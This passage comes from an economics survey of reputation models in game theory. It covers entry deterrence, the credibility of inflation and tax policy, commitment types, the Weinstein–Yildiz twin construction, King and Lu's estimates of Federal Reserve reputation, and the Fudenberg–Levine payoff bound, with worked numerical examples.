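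These are the best outcomes for the government, but there are also equilibria in which nobody ever invests. If a citizen doesn't invest, later citizens cannot see how the government would have treated that investment, so the government has no way to show that it can be trusted. In Phelan's model it still can, because it sets a visible tax rate even when nobody produces. His result that some production always returns therefore depends on the assumption that people still see the tax rate after they have stopped trusting the government.

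In the crisis model, trust can fall without any wrongdoing because citizens can't tell a justified tax from a betrayal. But they have no warning of a crisis, so the model doesn't capture Phelan's idea that trust can be lost in advance.

In *The Fiscal Alibi*, Lukyanov and Ly (2026) let the size of the government's need vary as well. An honest government collects exactly what it must spend, while an opportunist can demand the same amount and keep it. People decide how much to work in each of two periods. The opportunist never imitates small demands, because they bring in too little. It does imitate larger ones, and a larger demand damages its reputation just enough that the extra money exactly offsets the loss of later output it could seize. The opportunist gains if an honest government's needs become more variable around the same average, provided the change affects needs large enough to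 imitate.

In Lukyanov and Ly's model, an audit after an ordinary levy reveals the government's type but recovers no money and imposes no fine. Audits make hiding its type less valuable to the opportunist, so it either demands larger levies or confiscates everything more often. More frequent confiscation discourages work in the first period. People gain in the second period because they know better whether to work, but in some examples this gain is too small to justify any auditing.

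## Where the committed type comes from

In all three models, the strategic type gains by imitating a committed type, but the committed type keeps its promise for a different reason in each. In Kreps and Wilson's model it likes to fight entrants, in Barro's it can bind itself, and in Phelan's it has no choice.

The reason for a committed type's commitment makes no difference to the other players' calculations. Rivals need to know how often a committed incumbent would fight, and a strategic incumbent needs to know what rivals will conclude from a fight. For example, a central bank that sees no benefit in surprise inflation, so that h is zero in its loss function, would deliver zero inflation at every date, just as Barro's committed policymaker does. Replacing that policymaker with this bank would leave every reputation and forecast in his model the same.

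The reason a type is committed affects how much it loses by keeping its commitment. In the running example, Barro's committed policymaker lost a total of 0.78 because inflation was lower than expected at the last four dates. A bank with h equal to zero would follow the same path and, by its own standards, lose nothing. The reason also determines what else the type might do. An incumbent that merely likes fighting could still choose to share a market, which is why Kreps and Wilson needed an extra condition on beliefs. A policymaker who can make binding promises might prefer to promise something other than zero inflation.

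### An incumbent that might follow a fixed rule

Milgrom and Roberts also began with an incumbent that might profit from a fight, but dropped this idea in the 1982 version. In that version, every incumbent that chooses freely loses money by fighting, as the economist John McGee had argued when he called such price wars irrational. Entrants think the incumbent very probably chooses freely, but only the incumbent knows how much fighting would cost it. They also see a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of fighting every entrant, and another small chance that its rule is always to share the market. Entrants differ too, and some have such poor alternatives that they would enter even if they were certain of a fight.

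Because costs vary, nobody has to randomise. An incumbent that chooses freely fights if its cost is below a cutoff, which falls as the last market approaches. Later entrants who see a fight infer that the incumbent either has a low cost or always fights. If it shares a market, they know that it doesn't always fight, and Selten's argument applies to all the remaining markets. The type that always fights has no choice to make, so Milgrom and Roberts can prove, without further restrictions on beliefs, that the sequential equilibrium is unique.

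In Kreps and Wilson's model, price wars could break out only in the last few markets. Here they can also happen early, because entrants with poor alternatives come in at any stage and the chance that the incumbent always shares the market encourages someone to test it. With δ at 0.9 and many markets ahead, an incumbent that could keep out all later entrants with one fight would accept a loss of up to nine times what it gains from keeping one market to itself. If one entrant in five comes in regardless, it will accept a loss of only about 2.6 times that gain in a fight.

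As in Kreps and Wilson's model, an incumbent that always fights will not have to fight often. Suppose entrants earn nothing if the incumbent fights, and each could earn elsewhere at least three quarters of what it would earn from unopposed entry. Each fight then at least quadruples the probability that the incumbent follows the fighting rule. If that probability starts at about one in a thousand, the incumbent faces at most four entries, however many markets it has. The limit is nine entries if the probability starts at one in a million, and 14 if it starts at one in a billion.

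Milgrom and Roberts expect one of their results to hold well beyond this model, namely that people will give up more for a reputation they can use more often. If so, people who move often have less reason to build a reputation for honesty.

They suggest several reasons, besides a binding commitment, why entrants might suspect that the incumbent follows a fixed rule. The markets might be part of a larger game in which fighting pays. A firm is also a group of people, whose joint decisions need not maximise anything. Or its managers might believe that entrants expect past behaviour to continue, in which case fighting would be their best choice. None of this has to be true of the actual incumbent, and everyone can be fully rational as long as there is some doubt about it.

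### When every entrant knows that the incumbent is weak

The doubt need not even be about the incumbent. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two markets and three equally likely cases.

| Case | Incumbent | What the incumbent knows | What the first entrant knows | What the last entrant knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always fights | A | A | A or B |
| B | Chooses freely | B or C | B | A or B |
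| C | Chooses freely | B or C | C | C |

In cases B and C, the incumbent earns 1 in a market nobody enters, earns 0 in one it shares, and loses 0.2 by fighting. An entrant gets 1 if the incumbent shares, 0 if the incumbent fights, and 0.8 from staying out.

In case C both entrants know that the incumbent is weak, meaning it would rather share the market than fight. The incumbent also knows it is weak, but it can't tell case C from case B, so it doesn't know whether the last entrant knows this. The reasoning again starts from the last market.

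1. In the last market, an incumbent that chooses freely shares. The last entrant therefore enters in case C. If it can't tell A from B, it sees an even chance of a fight and expects 0.5 from entering, so it stays out and takes 0.8.
2. Suppose the first entrant comes in and the incumbent shares. The last entrant now knows that this isn't case A, so it enters, and the incumbent earns 0 in total.
3. Suppose the incumbent fights instead. In case B the last entrant has learned nothing, because an incumbent in case A would have fought too, so it stays out. In case C it enters anyway. The incumbent thinks B and C are equally likely, so it expects −0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.3 from fighting. It fights.
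4. The first entrant can work all this out, so it stays out, even in case C.

In case C, then, the first entrant stays out, although neither entrant thinks the incumbent could be committed. The first entrant and the incumbent both know that the incumbent is weak, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. The first entrant is still deterred because the incumbent thinks the last entrant may be unsure whether it is weak. With these payoffs, the incumbent would fight as long as it thought the chance that the last entrant was unsure was above one in five.

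### Rational players who seem committed

Unusual payoffs in the stage game easily explain a commitment type that always takes the same action, such as the central bank that sees no benefit in surprises. Other commitment types act according to what has happened earlier in the game. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson used one in 1982 to explain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player always does better in the current period by defecting, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Their type plays tit for tat, which means it cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. No fixed stage-game payoffs that a player knows would make that player follow tit for tat until the end.

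Weinstein and Yildiz prove that a rational player can behave like a committed type. For any finitely repeated game with commitment types, they construct another game in which every player may take any action and wants only to maximise the sum of its stage-game payoffs, and everyone knows this. A "twin" replaces each commitment type, and its beliefs make the committed plan the only reasonable one. The original strategic types still have the same beliefs about how others will behave, so they behave as before.

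The twin doesn't know its own payoffs. They depend mostly on whether its opponent rewards it, and slightly on whether it picks its own best action, which it has to learn from the opponent's moves. It believes that following the plan until the last period guarantees a reward then, and that deviating just before the end would forfeit that reward. The twin still follows the plan in the last period, when no later reward is possible, because by then it has learned which action is best for it, and the plan prescribes that action.

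Only a few specially constructed opponents behave this way. The twin thinks it will probably meet an ordinary opponent, but in that case its payoff is zero whatever it does, so it bases its choice on the unlikely opponents.

This construction assumes a lot. It needs many extra types with intricate beliefs, especially in long games, though their combined probability can be arbitrarily small. It also needs large differences in payoffs, since small ones have no effect in many games. Its most awkward requirement is that some players don't know their own payoffs, and whether the theorem holds without it is an open question. An incumbent may well be unsure what a price war will cost, but it is less plausible that it would have to learn this from its rivals' decisions to enter.

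Data would hardly help distinguish the two explanations. *Supplement to "Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games"* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2016) shows that their predicted frequencies of outcomes can be almost identical. If commitment types have a probability of 10% and all the unusual types in the new game a combined probability of 10.1%, the predictions differ by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

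### When every type is tempted

The twin still behaves exactly like a commitment type. Pei (2021), in *Trust and betrayals*, instead assumes that every type would gain by breaking the promise and that types differ only in how much they would gain. Each type knows its own gain, and the game has no last period.

Pei's 2020 version applies this to a government that taxes foreign investors. As in the earlier tax game, the government collects 0.25 at the normal rate and 1 by confiscating, and investors accept a confiscation risk of up to 60%. Suppose confiscation is worth only 0.5 to some governments, so they gain 0.25 over the normal rate instead of 0.75.

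The less tempted government gains nothing from investors' uncertainty, because it has no better type to imitate. To attract investment it must sometimes set the normal rate, so always setting the normal rate must be one of its best strategies. That strategy earns at most 0.25 per period, and the government could earn 0.25 even if everyone knew its type.

The more tempted government gains when investors don't know its type. Suppose the less tempted government confiscates 60% of the time when investors invest. Its average payoff in those periods is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4. Since its average over all periods can't exceed 0.25, investors can invest in at most 62.5% of periods. A more tempted government that confiscates equally often averages 0.7 when they invest, so its average over all periods is at most 0.625 × 0.7, or about 0.44, compared with no more than 0.25 if everyone knew its type.

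Pei proves that a patient government can get as close as it likes to these payoffs but can't do appreciably better. Only the smallest temptation that investors consider possible affects the limit. If the least tempted government gained 0.025 from confiscation, the more tempted one could average 0.66. The limit doesn't depend on how common the less tempted governments are, although the rarer they are, the more patient the government may have to be to get close to it.

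In Phelan's model, a single confiscation exposes the government as strategic. In Pei's model, even the least tempted government sometimes confiscates, so each confiscation lowers the government's reputation only a little, and a period of normal taxation raises it again. In the equilibrium Pei constructs, these rises and falls continue until the government has either built a perfect reputation or confiscated too often. After that, investors learn nothing more, and the government never confiscates again.

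Some theorists assume a type committed to randomising in the same way for ever, such as a government that confiscates 60% of the time. Pei finds that payoffs can hardly justify such a type. If the least tempted government were willing to randomise in every period, it would be equally happy to confiscate every time. A more tempted government would then strictly prefer to confiscate every time, and investors would soon notice, leaving that government with almost nothing. Only a government indifferent between all outcomes, including having no investors at all, would randomise for ever.

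Without a commitment type, Pei's model always has an equilibrium in which nobody ever invests, because investors expect confiscation and every type would confiscate. Adding a type that always sets the normal tax rate can rule out this equilibrium if the two sides move simultaneously, because investors see the rate even when they don't invest. It can't do so if investors move first and learn nothing about the government when nobody invests.

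Pei extends the analysis to entry and inflation, but lets inflation and expected inflation each take only two values. Barro had rejected restricting expectations in this way.

### Can the right type explain anything?

Kreps and Wilson suspected that a well-chosen doubt can produce almost any result, and they were largely right for long games between two long-run players. Weinstein and Yildiz cite a 1986 folk theorem by Fudenberg and Maskin, who obtained a wide range of behaviour in games with a known end by varying the commitment types. The twins don't help here, because the construction can supply a twin for any plan. Pei adds that a commitment type's behaviour doesn't respond to circumstances. Phelan's committed government would set the same tax rate even if confiscation became ten times as profitable.

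Milgrom and Roberts concede that the choice of types "may appear arbitrary" and suggest that a suspicion is robust if the behaviour it causes doesn't refute it. The suspicion that an incumbent always fights holds up until near the end of the game, because it gives other incumbents a reason to fight too. The suspicion that an incumbent always shares the market is refuted as soon as the incumbent fights an entrant.

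A stronger reply is that some results don't depend on exactly which types are possible. Milgrom and Roberts could have added incumbents that fight until a certain number of markets remain and then stop. As long as entrants still thought the incumbent might be a type that always fights, the equilibrium would look much the same. More generally, when a patient player faces short-run players, any positive probability that the patient player is a type that always takes the Stackelberg action puts a lower bound on that player's payoff, whatever other types are possible.

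Payoffs are less sensitive to the choice of committed type than behaviour is. Suppose that in Kreps and Wilson's one-in-ten example the strong incumbent fights only until five markets are left. Nobody fights in those five, so the earlier markets play out like the original game with five fewer markets, and entry begins with eight markets left instead of three. Over 20 markets a strategic incumbent's total payoff falls from 34 to 24, but over 1,000 markets its average payoff per market falls only from 1.994 to 1.984.

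Some predictions don't depend on the prior either. In Barro's model the prior affects when the policymaker starts to randomise, but from the date after that, expected inflation is 4.5% whatever the prior was. In Pei's model the limit on payoffs doesn't depend on the shares of the different types. These results still take the committed plan as given, though a policymaker who can make binding promises has reasons for choosing one plan over another.

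## When the committed policymaker chooses its own plan

Barro left open which inflation rate a committed policymaker should promise when the public has doubts.

In a one-period example, the public thinks the policymaker is equally likely to be committed or strategic, and a strategic policymaker would choose 10% inflation. If the committed policymaker has bound itself to zero, the public expects 5%. Inflation five points below expectations gives the committed policymaker a loss of 1/2, in units of h²/g, which is the same as its loss under discretion. Its loss is lowest, at 0.375, if it commits to 5%. In general, its best rate is (1 − μ)h/g, which is 9% when its reputation μ is 0.1.

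The committed policymaker's best plan depends on whose loss it minimises. Barro proposed minimising the average loss over both types. Zero inflation is then still best in a single period, because the strategic policymaker's gain from surprising people offsets the committed one's loss, leaving only the harm from inflation itself. Most later work instead has the committed policymaker minimise its own loss, knowing that it will keep its promise.

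With more than one period, the policymaker must also think about its later reputation. If it delivers inflation so low that no strategic policymaker would copy it, everyone learns that it is committed. But a public that doubts its commitment won't have expected such low inflation, and the surprise does harm.

### Going lower to prove a point

Vickers (1986), in *Signalling in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, studied this kind of proof using Barro and Gordon's inflation game and ideas from research on oligopoly. In the model, a "dry" policymaker cares more about low inflation, relative to unemployment, than a "wet" one does. People expect lower inflation from a policymaker they think is dry, so a dry policymaker may choose lower inflation than it otherwise would to show that it is dry.

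Suppose there are two periods, δ is 0.9 and the two types are equally likely. In a single period, a wet policymaker would choose 10% inflation and a dry one 8%, because h is a fifth lower for the dry type. Each type chooses the same rate in the last period. If the public believes by then that the policymaker is dry, it expects 8% inflation instead of 10%. That is worth 0.2 to a wet policymaker, or 0.18 when discounted to the first period.

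If the dry policymaker chose 8% in the first period too, a wet one would lose only 0.02 by copying it, so the public couldn't tell them apart. A wet policymaker would lose 0.18 by copying 4%, which just cancels the gain from being thought dry. The dry policymaker can therefore prove its type by going down to 4%. It loses 0.08 by doing so, less than the 0.144 it would lose if people thought it was wet. The public expects 7% in the first period, the average of 4% and 10%, and knows the policymaker's type in the second.

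In a two-period version of Barro's model, with the same δ and an even chance of each type, a strategic policymaker delivers zero inflation in the first period with probability 0.8, so zero inflation raises reputation only from 0.5 to 0.56. Barro's committed policymaker can't switch to a rate that the strategic type wouldn't copy. If it could, and still promised zero for the second period, it would have to make prices fall by 3.4% in the first. Its total loss would then be 0.73, compared with 0.50 if it put up with the imitation.

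### Choosing a plan for both periods

The committed policymaker may do better by changing its promises for both periods. Suppose it announces an inflation rate for each period at the start and must keep to both. A strategic policymaker makes the same announcement, since any other would reveal that it is strategic, and then decides whether to follow it. The table compares zero inflation with the plan that minimises the committed policymaker's loss. The committed policymaker's δ is 0.9 throughout.

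| Plan | Strategic policymaker's δ | Chance that it copies in period 1 | Expected inflation, period 1 | Expected inflation, period 2, if the policymaker kept to the plan | Committed policymaker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, then 0% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0% | 4.4% | 0.50 |
| 2.3%, then 3.5% (best) | 0.9 | 1 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 0.38 |
| 0%, then 0% | 0.3 | 0 | 5.0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 2.7%, then 1.1% (best) | 0.3 | 0 | 6.3% | 1.1% | 0.41 |

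When both types are equally patient, the committed policymaker's best plan is easier for a strategic policymaker to imitate. A promise of 2.3% is less tempting to break than a promise of zero, so a strategic policymaker is willing to keep it for certain in the first period. The public knows this and expects 2.3%, so the committed policymaker surprises no one until the second period. The public learns nothing about the policymaker's type in the first period, which makes the committed policymaker better off.

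When the strategic policymaker is much less patient, the committed policymaker gives up little by keeping it from copying. The best plan then starts with a large surprise, in which the public expects 6.3% and gets 2.7%. After that, everyone knows that the policymaker is committed, and the second promise can be much lower.

Lu found the same dependence on patience in a model of taxation. *Optimal policy with credibility concerns* (Lu 2013) considers a trustworthy government, which is bound by the tax rate it announces, and an opportunistic one, which can change the rate afterwards. The trustworthy government knows that people have doubts, and it can invest in its reputation by announcing a plan so demanding that an opportunist would be unlikely to carry it out. In the paper's 2010 version, a trustworthy government that is sufficiently more patient than an opportunist invests heavily in its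 reputation early on, and people can eventually tell the two apart for certain.

*Reputation and the Credibility of Inflation Plans* (Kostadinov and Roldán, 2024) studies a planner who cannot commit but chooses which inflation targets to announce. Some people think the planner might be bound by them. Ambitious targets promise low inflation but are more tempting to break, so the planner's reputation declines faster. The planner therefore prefers to bring inflation down gradually, because a milder promise is easier to keep. Economists usually justify gradual disinflation by pointing to wages and prices that adjust slowly, but nothing in this model's private sector makes inflation slow to fall.

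### Taxes when trust is low

Lu's committed tax rate depends on the government's patience, its initial reputation, and how strongly households' production responds to taxes. The tax game above illustrates the role of reputation. Suppose households trust the government with probability 0.35 and expect a strategic one to confiscate everything. At the normal rate of 25%, a household would produce only if the chance of escaping confiscation were at least 0.4, so nobody produces and even a committed government collects nothing. If it could bind itself to 14%, households would keep enough when they escaped confiscation to make up for the risk, and it would collect 0.14 from each of them. With trust below 0.3, no tax rate would be low enough. Lu uses this kind of reasoning to explain why governments with similar credibility problems respond to them differently.

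*Government Reputation in Ramsey Taxation* (Lukyanov and Ablyatifov, 2025) also finds that low trust calls for low taxes, but for a different reason. People in the model worry about how the government will use the revenue, because an opportunist can keep it instead of spending it all on public goods as an honest government does.

A unit of public goods adds one unit to welfare, so a unit of revenue adds μ on average, where μ is the government's reputation, the probability that it is honest. Taxes also reduce private consumption. If people value a unit of private consumption at more than μ even when there are no taxes, the best policy is not to tax, although everyone would like some public goods. The cutoff for μ is therefore the marginal utility of private consumption at zero taxes. (A very small tax hardly distorts work, so distortion doesn't affect the cutoff.) With logarithmic utility,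 the cutoff is one divided by untaxed output, so if output is 2, a well-meaning government should tax only if μ exceeds one half. Above the cutoff, the best amount of revenue rises with μ.

In the repeated version, people see an imperfect signal of whether the public goods were delivered. Raising and spending money therefore also helps people learn whether the government is honest. This makes some taxation worthwhile at a lower level of trust than in a single period, and better monitoring lowers that cutoff further. In one version, an opportunistic government always keeps the money. Lukyanov and Ablyatifov also let it deliver the public goods at a small cost to look honest, and they find that the cutoff remains and revenue still rises with reputation.

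Both types set the same tax in this model, so an honest government can't use the tax rate to set itself apart, as it can in Lu's model, and its reputation depends on what it delivers.

Lukyanov and Ablyatifov also conclude that the split between a labour tax and a broad tax on output is indeterminate once total revenue and the combined disincentive to work are given. This looks doubtful, because two conditions on two tax rates allow only one split unless firms make no profits. Firms do make profits in the model, since it assumes diminishing returns.

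### Cold turkey or gradualism

In Barro's model, output depends on how inflation compares with what people expected for the same period. Most later monetary research uses the New Keynesian model, in which firms set prices with an eye to future inflation:

inflation now = β × expected inflation next period + κ × output gap + shock.

The output gap is the difference between output and its normal level, β is the private sector's discount factor, and κ measures how strongly output affects prices. A promise about next year's inflation now affects this year's output, so the committed policymaker has to plan the whole path of inflation.

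*Policy design with private sector skepticism in the textbook New Keynesian model* (King, Lu and Pasten, 2012) derives the best plan for a committed policymaker who wants low inflation and output somewhat above normal. The policymaker chooses the whole plan at the start, to minimise the discounted sum of squared deviations from both targets, and then keeps to it. It can't control inflation exactly, so one low reading doesn't prove it is committed. The public compares each reading with what a committed and an uncommitted policymaker would each have aimed for.

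If everyone trusted this policymaker, it would start with fairly high inflation and bring it down slowly, because a disinflation that people believe in raises output. When people have doubts but initial reputation is at least 50%, the best policy starts with lower inflation than it would under full trust, often with falling prices for a while. This resembles the "cold turkey" disinflation that some economists recommended around 1980. The policy causes a recession, which is longer and deeper when initial reputation is lower.

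At an initial reputation of 25%, though, King and colleagues find that the policymaker should reduce inflation gradually, because building a reputation quickly from that level would sacrifice too much output. Even with the gradual approach, there is a deep recession. Gradualism is also best at every level of reputation if the weak policymaker always aims for the committed one's inflation rate plus a premium. Choosing lower inflation then doesn't widen the gap between the two types' inflation rates, so the public learns nothing more from it.

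Lu, King and Pasten (2016), in *Optimal reputation building in the New Keynesian model*, turn this into advice for a newly appointed central banker who really is committed. The central banker should resist the temptation to begin with high but declining inflation, and should reverse any miss of the inflation target rather than accommodate it.

More recent papers return to Vickers's question of what a central bank prefers. In *Reassessing Central Bank Reputation* (Caravello, Carrasco and Martínez-Bruera, 2025), people know the long-run inflation target but not how much the bank cares about stable inflation when a shock hits. A bank with a reputation for caring a lot faces a smaller rise in short-run inflation expectations after each shock. It therefore responds more aggressively to shocks that push up costs than a short-sighted bank with the same preferences. A European Central Bank working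 paper by Bocola and co-authors (2026) reaches a similar result for long-run expectations. Because people infer the central bank's objective from what it does, the bank raises interest rates more after a bad supply shock and accepts lower output. The size of the extra increase depends on how strongly long-run expectations react to interest-rate surprises.

### US inflation since 1968

King and Lu (2025), in *Evolving Reputation for Commitment*, apply the New Keynesian version to American data. Their committed policymaker takes office, announces a plan covering every future shock, and carries it out. It chooses the plan that maximises its own expected payoff over its term, accounting for the plan's effects on what people expect, how fast they learn, and what an opportunist would do. The opportunist makes the same announcements but does what is best for the current quarter. Each quarter, a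 new policymaker has a 3% chance of taking over and usually inherits the old one's reputation.

Unlike Barro's strategic policymaker, this opportunist chooses higher inflation when people expect higher inflation. If they expect the 1.5% target, it aims for only half a percentage point above that. But as people learn that it is an opportunist, they expect more inflation and it chooses more, until inflation is about eight points above target. King and Lu use this spiral to explain the inflation of the 1970s.

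The public learns the policymaker's type faster when the two types would choose inflation rates that are further apart. With the noise that King and Lu assume, if inflation exactly matches the committed plan in a given quarter, the odds that the policymaker is committed are multiplied by about 1.4 when the gap is one percentage point, and by 4 when it is two. A committed policymaker with a poor reputation therefore has good reason to widen the gap, and in King and Lu's solution the gap is widest when reputation is low.

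This conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier advice to go slowly from a low reputation, because a committed policymaker can set inflation two or three percentage points below an opportunist's and still be far above a 1.5% target. The weak policymaker also followed a fixed rule in the 2012 paper, whereas here it lowers its own inflation when expectations fall.

The data are the Survey of Professional Forecasters' inflation forecasts for one and three quarters ahead, from late 1968 to the third quarter of 2024. King and Lu assume that temporary shocks, such as a jump in oil prices, affect the nearer forecast more, while a change in reputation affects both. This lets them use the two forecasts to estimate the shock and the reputation in each quarter.

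| | Estimated reputation |
|---|---|
| 1969 | About 0.7 |
| End of 1980 | Near 0 |
| End of the 1982–83 recession | Above 0.4 |
| 1987 | Above 0.6 |
| After 2000 | Above 0.8 |

Reputation rose after 1981 under Paul Volcker, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1979 to 1987. In the model, inflation falls from about 10% in 1981 to 4% by the end of the recession, close to what happened, because the committed policymaker aims for inflation two to three percentage points lower than an opportunist would. King and Lu then replace this policymaker with a committed one that ignores its effect on people's beliefs. Given the same shocks, its policy stays close to an opportunist's, reputation remains around 0.2, and inflation takes much longer to fall.

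King and Lu don't use actual inflation to estimate reputation, so they can check the model against it. The model's average squared error is 1.32, compared with 1.58 for the survey's own one-quarter-ahead forecast. The improvement is modest, and the professional forecasts already follow inflation closely. The model's estimates also draw on the whole sample, including later quarters that the forecasters couldn't see, but King and Lu report that the match remains close when they use only the data available at each date.

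King and Lu also test whether forecasters' ten-year predictions react more to surprises at some times than at others. If the gap between the types widens as reputation falls, people should learn more from a surprise when reputation is fairly low than when it is high. In 130 quarters from 1991 to 2024, a regression that assumes a constant reaction explains 16% of the variation in forecast revisions. Allowing for learning with a constant gap raises this to 19%, and letting the gap widen as reputation falls raises it to 25%. The ranking favours the theory, but three quarters of the variation remains unexplained, and they derive their measure of reputation in this test from the same ten-year forecasts.

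The estimates identify a slow-moving component of inflation forecasts, which the model assumes is reputation for commitment. Forecasts at both horizons could have moved in much the same way if forecasters had instead changed their minds about the Federal Reserve's target or about how long oil shocks last. King and Lu also set the model's parameters beforehand, and chose the policymaker's output target partly so that an opportunist's inflation could reach the heights of the 1970s, so the size of the peak is not independent evidence. They use "policymaker" to cover political pressure on monetary policy too, so the policymaker does not have to be the Federal Reserve.

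The historical account is least informative about imitation, the mechanism at the centre of Barro's model. King and Lu's opportunist cares only about the current quarter, so it never keeps inflation low to protect its reputation. In the 2022 version, King and Lu found that policy without commitment tracks US inflation before 1981 and policy with commitment tracks it afterwards. Strategic policymakers who cared about the future might also have kept inflation low after 1981 to protect their reputations. The model can't be used to test this explanation because it excludes such policymakers by assumption.

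## How much a reputation is worth: the Fudenberg–Levine bound in the three games

To put a value on a reputation in the models so far, someone has to solve for the behaviour of every type, and start again if another type is possible. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, avoided this by looking for a lower bound on the payoff instead of an exact solution. Their long-run player faces an endless line of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows everything that happened before. Suppose there is some chance, however small, that this player is a type that always takes the Stackelberg action. Then in every Nash equilibrium a strategic player's average payoff exceeds a bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as δ approaches 1. (The average here is the discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ, so earning 2 in every period gives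 an average of 2.)

### Counting the doubtful periods

*Reputation* (Manea 2016) sets out the proof in a few lines. The proof starts by supposing that a strategic player takes the Stackelberg action in every period, whether or not that is its equilibrium strategy.

1. Let p be the probability that the short-run players gave to the promised action just before they saw it. A committed type takes it for certain, so Bayes' rule divides reputation by p.
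2. Call a period doubtful if p was at most x. In a doubtful period reputation grows by a factor of at least 1/x. In any other period it stays the same or rises, because p is never above 1.
3. After K doubtful periods, reputation is at least μ₀/xᴷ. It can't exceed 1, so K is at most ln μ₀/ln x.

Now choose x so that short-run players who think the promise more likely than x respond as they would to a binding commitment. A player that always keeps its promise then earns its Stackelberg payoff, u*, in all but K periods. At worst those K periods come first and each brings the lowest payoff, m, that it can get while keeping its promise. Its average payoff is therefore at least

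(1 − δᴷ)m + δᴷu*.

The strategic player could have followed this plan, so in equilibrium it can't earn less.

The bound depends on the starting reputation μ₀ only through its logarithm, so a prior of one in a million allows just twice as many doubtful periods as a prior of one in a thousand. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, notes that the shortfall from the Stackelberg payoff is roughly proportional to (1 − δ) ln(1/μ₀), so the shortfall can be small even when μ₀ is much smaller than 1 − δ. For a fixed δ, though, the bound becomes useless as μ₀ goes to zero.

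Manea also gives an upper bound. Short-run players can be badly wrong about the strategic type's behaviour in only a limited number of periods, so a patient strategic type that doesn't randomise can't do much better than its Stackelberg payoff. More patience therefore leaves fewer possible payoffs here, whereas in the folk theorem it allows more.

### Nine fights, four tax years and 23 points of inflation

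In the entry game, x is 1/2. With a prior of one in a thousand, ln 0.001/ln 0.5 is 9.97, so an incumbent that always fights will face at most nine entrants, as in Kreps and Wilson's model, but in an endless game the nine entries could come at any time. With m = −1 and u* = 2, the incumbent's average payoff is at least 3δ⁹ − 1.

All households in the tax game produce if the chance of the normal rate is above 0.4. If types are fixed and μ₀ is 0.02, some households may not produce in at most four periods while the government keeps to the normal rate, because ln 0.02/ln 0.4 is 4.27. The government's average revenue is then at least 0.25δ⁴.

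Inflation forecasts have no such cutoff, because the public can expect any rate between zero and 10%, so we have to choose one. We use 2%, a fifth of the discretionary rate. If inflation never exceeds 10%, a forecast above 2% means that people think the chance of zero inflation is below 0.8. With μ₀ = 0.1, ln 0.1/ln 0.8 is 10.3, so the forecast can exceed 2% in at most ten periods of zero inflation. In Barro's example it did so in four.

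Adding up the public's doubts works better for forecasts than counting them. Mailath and Samuelson present an argument of this kind by Olivier Gossner. If inflation is always zero, the probabilities p that the public assigns to zero inflation in successive periods multiply to at least μ₀, so the values of −ln p add up to at most ln(1/μ₀), or 2.3. Expected inflation, as a share of the discretionary rate, is at most 1 − p, which is never more than −ln p. The forecasts for all periods therefore add up to at most 2.3 × 10%, or 23 percentage points, compared with 17.5 for Barro's. In each period, a bank that delivers zero inflation has a loss, in units of h²/g, equal to expected inflation as a share of the discretionary rate, so its average loss is at most 2.3(1 − δ).

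| | Entry | Taxation | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reputation | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Doubtful if the promise has a probability of at most | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Most doubtful periods possible | 9 | 4 | 10 |
| Discretionary outcome | Earns 0 | Collects 0 | Loses 0.5 |
| Guaranteed average at δ = 0.9 | At least 0.16 | At least 0.16 | Loses at most 0.23 |
| Guaranteed average at δ = 0.99 | At least 1.74 | At least 0.24 | Loses at most 0.023 |
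| Stackelberg outcome | Earns 2 | Collects 0.25 | Loses 0 |

The bound is weak for a player of ordinary patience. In the entry game, it falls below zero when δ is under 0.885, though the incumbent can always get zero by sharing every market. Yet Kreps and Wilson's incumbent could deter entry with a δ just over 1/2. In Phelan's model with fixed types, every household produces from the start if δ is above 3/4, so at δ = 0.9 the government collects 0.25, compared with a bound of 0.16.

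### Any equilibrium, and almost any other types

In exchange, the bound is general. It depends on the prior only through the probability of the Stackelberg type. The count stays the same if rivals also suspect that the incumbent always shares, fights only in alternate markets, or follows some stranger strategy. Wolitzky points out that the players need not even be in equilibrium. The bound holds as long as the short-run players respond as well as they can to some strategy the long-run player might be using, and the long-run player does as well as it can against such responses.

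The theorem also needs no condition on which beliefs are plausible, because its committed type, like the one in Milgrom and Roberts's model, makes no choices. Short-run players only have to predict correctly what the long-run player will do. The tax game with fixed types showed that they don't have to learn which type they face.

As Li and Pei stress, the theorem restricts payoffs, not behaviour, so quite different paths of play can satisfy it. The endless entry game with δ = 0.9 and a prior of one in a thousand is an example. In one equilibrium both types would fight any entrant, so nobody enters and the incumbent averages 2. In another, the first rival enters and a strategic incumbent shares the market, which proves that it is strategic. Everyone then switches to the trigger strategy of the game without hidden types, and no one enters again. The strategic incumbent averages 1.8. It shares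 because it would lose 1 by fighting the first rival and gain nothing later, since later rivals stay out either way. The definition of equilibrium allows this, though it seems strange that rivals would stay out after learning that the incumbent is strategic.

More exotic types can raise the bound. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the government is a type that confiscates at random half the time. Households would produce for such a government, and its payoff would average 0.625. In the game without hidden types, no equilibrium gives the government more than 0.25. Mailath and Samuelson's version of the bound guarantees a strategic government at least about 0.5 at δ = 0.999 but nothing at δ = 0.99, because households need far longer to recognise a random pattern than a constant one. Fudenberg and Levine extended their theorem to random and imperfectly observed actions in 1992. Pei's doubts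 about whether any real government would behave like this apply here too.

### When nobody sees the promise kept

The count works only if people who doubt the promise then see whether the player keeps it. Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result needs modifying when the players don't move simultaneously, and Mailath and Samuelson give an example from the original paper. A customer decides whether to buy, and the firm then decides how hard to work. If the customer buys, high effort gives each of them 1, while low effort gives the firm 2 and the customer −1. If the customer doesn't buy, both get 0.

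If customers think high effort is unlikely, they don't buy, so nobody observes the firm's effort. Its reputation therefore doesn't change, the next customer doesn't buy either, and the firm earns 0 however patient it is. A single purchase would let customers observe effort, so one also has to explain why a strategic firm would cheat a lone customer. It would do so if later customers forgave it, because it would then get 2 immediately and 1 in every later period. This is the rewarded confession again, but here the firm earns 0 because no customer ever gives it the chance to confess.

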